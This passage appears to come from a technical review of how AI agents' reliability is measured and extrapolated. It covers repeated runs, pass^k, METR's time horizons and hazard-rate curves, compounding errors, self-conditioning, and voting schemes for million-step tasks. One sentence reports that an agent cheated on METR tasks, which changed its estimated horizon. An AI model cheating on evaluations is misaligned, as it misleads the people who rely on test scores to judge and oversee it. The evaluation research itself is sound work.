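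They then studied how many runs per task are worth doing. They used a benchmark of simulated business work with five scenarios, such as retail and banking support, each containing about 100 tasks. From up to 40 runs per task, they repeatedly drew random subsets of n runs without replacement and calculated the scenario's success rate and its error for each n. Additional runs narrowed the interval by less and less, because repeating tasks does not reduce the between-task term. With 100 tasks and the values of B and W above, the standard error would fall from 4.6 points at one run per task to 3.4 at five, but only to 3.0 at forty.

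The framework applies the same calculation one level up, with scenarios in place of tasks. The untrained version of the model in the case study averaged between 46% and 64%, depending on the scenario. This spread across the five scenarios alone implies a standard error of about 3 points when estimating the model's average for business work in general. Adding more tasks within the same five scenarios would do little to reduce that error.

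Repeats are much more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. If both tend to fail on the same tasks, most of the variation in difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task. B then measures only how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the between-task part of the standard error was about a sixth of the within-task part. Averaging 36 repeats would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter of its single-run value. Dozens of repeats can therefore be worthwhile for choosing between similar agents, even though they do little to improve an estimate of how often either one will fail on new work.

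### Why steps are not independent samples

Runs of the same task are an example of clustered data, and so are the steps of one run. If each cluster has m observations and any two of them have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur's discount for prompts written in families comes from the same calculation. For repeated runs of one task, ρ is the between-task share of the variance, B/(B + W), which is 0.43 in the 50-task example. The 500 runs therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 103 runs on separate tasks would.

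Suppose testers observe 100 runs of 1,000 steps each and want to estimate the failure rate per step. With a correlation of only 0.01 between steps of the same run, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the 100,000 steps give about as much information as 9,100 independent ones.

If steps fail 1% of the time on average and the correlation ρ between steps of the same run is 0.01, one failure raises the chance of failure at any other step of that run from 1% to about 2%. Longer runs barely increase the effective sample size, because it can never exceed the number of runs divided by ρ, here 10,000. Making every run ten times as long would raise the effective sample size from 9,100 to about 9,900, whereas doubling the number of runs would double it.

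The formula assumes that any two steps of a run are equally correlated, as they might be if the agent misread its instructions at the start. If a mistake only affects the next few steps, the loss is smaller and does not keep growing with the length of the run. Testers can estimate the correlation only if they have recorded failures. Without any, they can treat each run as one observation. If 100 independent runs of 1,000 steps contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that such a run contains a failure is about 3%, however correlated its steps are.

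Ignoring clusters can make a result look much more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Someone who relies on an agent to do the same job every day needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

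It is tempting to calculate pass^k from the average success rate. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80%, and 0.8^10 is 11%. But the tasks in the reliable half succeed ten times in a row with certainty, so the correct figure is

½ × 1^10 + ½ × 0.6^10 ≈ 50%

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues show the same effect over five attempts:

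| Agent | Average success rate | All five succeed: from the average | All five succeed: observed | At least one succeeds: from the average | At least one succeeds: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 10% | 49.1% | 99% | 76.2% |

The average makes the agents look much less consistent than they are, and much more likely to succeed on a retry. But it is the right figure to use if every job is a new random draw from the same mix of tasks. In that case, the 80% agent completes ten in a row only 11% of the time, because it will probably meet several of the difficult ones. The 30-day forecast for the agent that looks after servers therefore depends on whether each day brings the same work or something new.

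Unequal tasks also make the agent appear to become more reliable over time. In the 80% example, a task that has succeeded in all of its first nine runs has a 99.6% chance of succeeding in the tenth. This is because almost all tasks with nine successes come from the reliable half, not because the agent has improved.

An average can also hide gains and losses on individual tasks. In the case study by Milletarì and Kundu, further training raised a model's success rate on banking-support tasks from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls will be noise. Across all scenarios, the training had no statistically clear effect on the chance of at least one success in five attempts. It mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

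To estimate pass^k for one task from N runs with c successes, testers count what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for five straight successes is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overestimates on average.

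The formula works only for k up to N. A short series of successes is also weak evidence that an agent never fails a task. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Five passes out of five on a case are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45% on that case.

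Predictions for much larger k depend almost entirely on the tasks with no observed failures. Suppose each task in the reliable half of the 80% example actually succeeds 99.9% of the time. If that half contains 25 tasks and testers run each one ten times, they have a 78% chance of seeing no failures. Averaged over all tasks, the probability of ten straight successes would still be about 50%, but the probability of a thousand straight successes would be 18%.

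## METR's time horizons: extrapolating success from short tasks to long ones

Repeated runs show how often an agent will succeed on the same tasks. To forecast how it will do on longer, untested tasks, testers also need to know how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures this with software tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Researchers have used its results to make forecasts for task lengths and reliability levels that the tasks barely cover.

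### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time people typically need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no usable times, so it relied on an expert's estimate. The AI agent then makes about six to eight separate attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

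METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls around that point. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

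The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore can't be compared with the 720 machine hours of the agent that looks after servers for 30 days.

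METR also counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A month of looking after servers might consist mostly of short, unrelated jobs. If so, even a time horizon of a month would not show that the agent could complete them all without a failure.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. This is the constant hazard rate from the sample-size arithmetic, with human working time in place of machine time. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life:

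P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The formula also gives a horizon for any level of reliability. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord suggested that an agent's chance of success may fall exponentially with task length because a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Agents would behave like this if they were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

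Ord compared exponential curves with METR's logistic ones for six agents and judged that the two fitted about equally well, although the exponential curves had one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR's estimate was 0.25, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord called this evidence only suggestive because he had not run a formal statistical comparison.

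People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### Refitting the data with a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull model. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

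P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A shape parameter k of 1 gives Ord's half-life model, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every agent and had changed little as agents improved. The second finding suggests that newer agents have a lower hazard at every length but a curve of much the same shape. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

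The curves can agree at 50% and still differ widely elsewhere. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, they give:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 30-minute task | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | about 1 in a million | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
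| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 1.2 minutes |

The Weibull curve predicts a higher success rate than the half-life curve on tasks longer than two hours, and a lower one on shorter tasks. Someone who wants the agent to attempt a week's work, and can check the result and throw away failures, would therefore prefer the Weibull curve to be right, while someone who needs 99% reliability would prefer the half-life curve.

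### Whether the hazard really falls during a task

A k below 1 could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, perhaps because an agent that has understood the task in its first hour rarely fails later. If so, extrapolating from clean one-hour tests would overstate the risk of a 30-day run, which would be encouraging for the server agent.

METR's data can't establish this because they show whether an attempt failed, but not when it went wrong. The success rates at two hours and eight hours also come from different tasks, so the curve does not follow any one task through time.

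Mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same falling curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half of its tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55. After four hours, 67% of the attempts at easy tasks are still on course, but only 2% of the attempts at hard ones. The average hazard among the surviving attempts is then

(0.1 × e^(−0.4) + 1 × e^(−4)) / (e^(−0.4) + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.12

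Although the hazard did not change on any task, the average has fallen by more than three quarters because almost all the hard tasks have dropped out.

This agent would succeed on 78% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter k of 0.64, close to what Hamilton found for real agents. So an ordinary mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to explain a k of about 0.6. Ord had noted in his 2025 paper that the hazard could be constant on every task without looking constant in the average.

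There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success.

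Mixed difficulty therefore probably explains at least part of the falling hazard, and may explain all of it. The lower k for people (0.37, against 0.6 for agents) might mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, but the human figure also pools people of different ability, which lowers k as mixed difficulty does.

To separate the two explanations, testers would have to record when each attempt went wrong, or run the same task at several lengths. Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction by analysing failed runs, and found that the median fault came 18% of the way through. Faults that early are consistent with a falling hazard, but they would also be common at a constant hazard if the tasks were so hard that nearly every run failed.

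Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If hazard falls during a run, an agent that has worked for four hours without a mistake has become less likely to make one, whatever it does next. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, the four hours suggest only that this task is easy, and the agent's next task may not be. For the server agent, a first week without mistakes might just mean that the week's work was easy.

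If the agent gets four random two-hour tasks in a row, with a 50% chance of success on each, its chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or 6%, whichever curve is right. This is lower than the 20% chance on a single eight-hour task, but the same as the half-life forecast for one.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

All these curves assume that longer tasks are harder in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of all the AI systems that attempted it. They then fitted a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty.

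Task difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them to some families of related tasks and predicting the results on others. Their curves did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a logistic curve with the same slope for every system. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the method matters less for the latest agents.

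Their result is still a reason for caution when extrapolating to longer tasks. If difficulty can stay level between 2 and 30 minutes, it can also level off or rise sharply somewhere beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the line should continue.

### The dispute over the 80% and 99% horizons

METR publishes 80% horizons, but they are less independent of the 50% horizons than they appear. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, as one of the original paper's main authors explains in a METR note. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall.

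Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve gives success rates very close to 100% on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR measured this effect in March 2026 by changing the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The agent's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

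METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to the note on the method's limits, measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% also takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Without those tasks, the 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. (The gap in the table is only about twelvefold because the result is sensitive to the exact slope.) The logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible a priori. He concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

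METR's own comparison did not clearly favour one curve either. METR fitted several curves and tested each on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about as well.

Experiments on short tasks could help distinguish the two curves. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the Weibull curve implies 11 or 12 failures on 300 one-minute tasks, and the logistic curve implies two or three. But if 1% of the tasks were broken, they would add about three failures. The METR note gives a more extreme example of this problem, where every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero if defects limited every agent to a 98% success rate.

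The Weibull curve may be too pessimistic about very short tasks, at least for people, even if it describes longer ones well. With a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it predicts that people would fail about 5% of tasks that take five seconds. METR cites research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at 0.5% to 1%.

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is reasonable if the curve relating success to task length keeps the same shape. But METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so their similar growth is weak evidence about very rare failures, such as those that make up the last 1%.

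### Measurements at the edge of the task suite

As agents improved, METR was left with too few tasks they could not do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None takes longer than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Its March analysis, after correcting an error that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%, gave these results for Opus 4.6:

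| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate so much mainly because they included five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. The difference between the two figures shows that a handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially.

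The noise correction adjusts for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. The size of the correction is very uncertain, because estimating it requires extrapolating from data with added noise to data with none.

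These alternatives all lie within the 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Cheating caused an even wider spread in METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the agent had cheated. The two higher figures come from extending the fitted curve well beyond the longest task in the suite.

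The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the times humans take to complete the tasks as uncertain. An error in those times as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so it does not change the growth rate. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that would change the growth rate and that ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

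However, the growth rate has increased. The original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, they would have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months after its publication, but they grew about sixfold, according to METR's note on the method's limits.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds some tasks that would take people far longer than the original suite's, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but agents did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example,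 its staff found none of the results useful.

The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the range. But their lengths are estimated rather than measured, and METR's earlier analysis found that estimates were noisier.

### Success on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is rarely true of ordinary work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Anyone using METR's results to forecast how agents will do on a company's own work therefore has to account for differences in the kind of task as well as its length.

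OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison from inside one company. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first. If the hazard were constant, success in the second row would be roughly the square of success in the first, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The observed rates were much higher, so extrapolating from the half-life underestimates success on longer tasks here too.

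This doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task, because OpenAI's tasks also vary in difficulty. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving.

OpenAI's agents succeeded much less often than METR's horizons would suggest. In October, they still completed slightly less than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, whereas METR had put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March. The agents and tasks differ, and OpenAI's success rates are its own estimates, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

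Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also growing. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The comparison covers only four months at one company, and 80% horizons are sensitive to the choice of curve. But it is a fair objection to using METR's horizons to forecast how long a task an agent can complete in ordinary work.

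## Simple repeated-step tasks: from single-step accuracy to a million steps

METR's tasks vary so much in difficulty that its data cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the same simple step over and over and checking every answer. The steps are then about equally hard, so any change in the error rate during a run must come from the length of the run or from what the model has already written.

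### LeCun's compounding argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) that language models are unreliable on long answers because they write one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He called these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

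The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Dropping the assumption that the model can't recover from errors changes the result most. Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model can go off track and return. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 1% chance of leaving it, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of returning. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. With the same 1% error rate, LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Miranda offers the alternative as a hypothesis to test on real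 systems, and it applies only where errors can be undone.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to a different assumption, arguing that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. This is plausible, but it doesn't refute the argument by itself. If 10 tokens in every 100 have a 10% chance of error and the rest have none, a 100-token answer is correct 35% of the time, compared with 37% if every token has a 1% chance of error. Concentration helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer.

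The argument has not predicted the behaviour of whole systems well. Agents now complete tasks that require writing many thousands of tokens, so they must either make very few fatal errors per token or repair most of the errors they make. The formula is still useful for tasks where a single wrong step ruins the result.

### Why small gains in step accuracy matter

Let p now stand for step accuracy, the chance of getting one step right. Under LeCun's assumptions, a run of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest run that the model can complete at that rate:

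H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 50%, a model with 99% step accuracy can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. When the step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length.

The same gain in accuracy therefore adds many more steps to H when a model is already accurate. Going from 80% to 81% adds a fraction of a step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. Each doubling of H takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. H rises from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8 as step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%.

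The formula magnifies measurement errors in the same way. If testers see 10 errors in 1,000 steps, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts H between 38 and 144 steps. Two models with almost the same score on a short test can therefore differ several-fold in H.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each step the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

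This design tests execution, meaning carrying out a known procedure correctly many times. It rules out two common explanations for failure on long tasks. The model doesn't have to plan, because the testers choose the word at every step, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have been 86%.

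The small number of samples explains only part of this gap. Sinha and colleagues ran each model on 100 different sequences. If a model got all 100 first steps right, we could say with 95% confidence that its step accuracy was above 97%. At a constant 97%, it would still have only an even chance of reaching step 23 without an error.

Accuracy also fell during the runs, although a single early mistake did not make every later step count as an error. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

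Testing the parts of the task separately would not have revealed the problem. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, found that they could keep a counter that went up by one at each step. Holding on to a number is therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the amount of other work in each step matters.

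### The effect of a model's own errors

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

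Larger models handled long tasks better. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at step 100, but they were still vulnerable to self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer had a much larger effect. When the Qwen3 models used their built-in thinking mode, their accuracy at step 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because developers train this mode by rewarding correct results, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier steps. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Showing a model only the most recent steps reduced this problem, but that works here only because the next total depends on nothing older than the previous one.

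Reasoning also increased how much work a model could do in one answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached at most six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5's error rate per step were constant, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

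Other experiments suggest that self-conditioning also occurs in tasks other than sums. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into models' conversations, and performance dropped further as the number of earlier mistakes grew. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates because it is often unclear which step of a run was wrong.

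### What this does to a forecast from early steps

Self-conditioning can't affect when the first error happens, because until then the model's history contains no errors of its own. The chance of a flawless run depends only on accuracy after a correct history. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B didn't reach step 15 without an error. Its accuracy after a correct history must have been lower than its first step suggested.

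What self-conditioning changes is how many errors follow the first. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model. Let q be the error rate after a correct history, and suppose each earlier error adds c to the chance of an error at every later step. The average error rate at step t is then about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

The paper does not fit these values to data, but an example shows how misleading the early steps could be. If q is 0.1% and c is 5 percentage points, the average error rate is 0.1% at step 1, about 1% at step 50 and 12% at step 100. Extrapolating from the first ten steps, a tester would expect about 0.13 errors per 100-step run, but the formula gives 2.6, about twenty times as many. About 90% of runs would still have no errors, and almost all of the errors would occur in the few runs that had gone wrong early.

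The right forecast therefore depends on what the company counts as a failure. If any error is a failure, testers need the error rate after a correct history, measured at late steps as well as early ones. But minor errors are acceptable in most deployments, and in those deployments self-conditioning matters. If the agent that looks after servers for 30 days mislabels a few files in its first week, the company may not count that as a failure, but those errors could make a serious mistake in the third week more likely.

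Tests with edited histories have another limit for agents. The errors in the running-sum experiment existed only in the conversation, but an agent's error may also remain in a file or database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the agent's record and the state of its environment separately. It found that removing an error from the record made results worse if the error's consequences remained in the environment, perhaps because the agent did not know it had something to repair.

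### A million steps without an error

The formula for H implies that a model needs an error rate of about 1 in 1.5 million to have an even chance of completing a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that completed a task of this length using a model that on its own made an error roughly once in a thousand steps. MAKER has several copies of the model vote on every step.

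The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which gave models an explicit procedure for a version of the puzzle, found that the models' failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors.

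MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the model contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure that determines the next move. The model returns that move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the history, so no long conversation or record of past errors can build up.

For each move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all wrong answers are the same, so the right answer has probability p and a single wrong one has probability 1 − p. Consider any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first is (p/(1 −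 p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of an error after voting is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At p = 99%, each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead k | Chance of an error at each step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance that the whole run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
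| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Voting on each step takes little computation, because reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes on average. Voting on long stretches of work would be impractical, because at 99% step accuracy a copy would get 1,000 moves in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts.

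Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each candidate model's error rate from a random sample of steps. They could do this without playing the game through, because the procedure determines the correct position and move at every step. The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and calculated that k = 3 would give the run at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, k = 3 is enough if the model's error rate is below about 0.36%.

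MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicted. On its own, the success of this single run shows at 95% confidence only that such runs succeed more than 5% of the time. The record of votes is more informative because it covers every step.

### Measuring common errors to predict rare ones

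To show directly, at 95% confidence, that a system has at least an even chance of completing the puzzle, testers would need about 4.5 million steps without an error. To show that it has at least a 95% chance, they would need about 61 million. MAKER's designers used a much smaller sample because single votes are wrong often enough to measure, and they calculated from that error rate how often voting would still choose a wrong step.

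Suppose testers find 100 errors in 10,000 single votes. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Across that interval, the chance of completing the run is between 14% and 56% with k = 3, but at least 97% with k = 4. Testers can compensate for an imprecise estimate by requiring one more vote.

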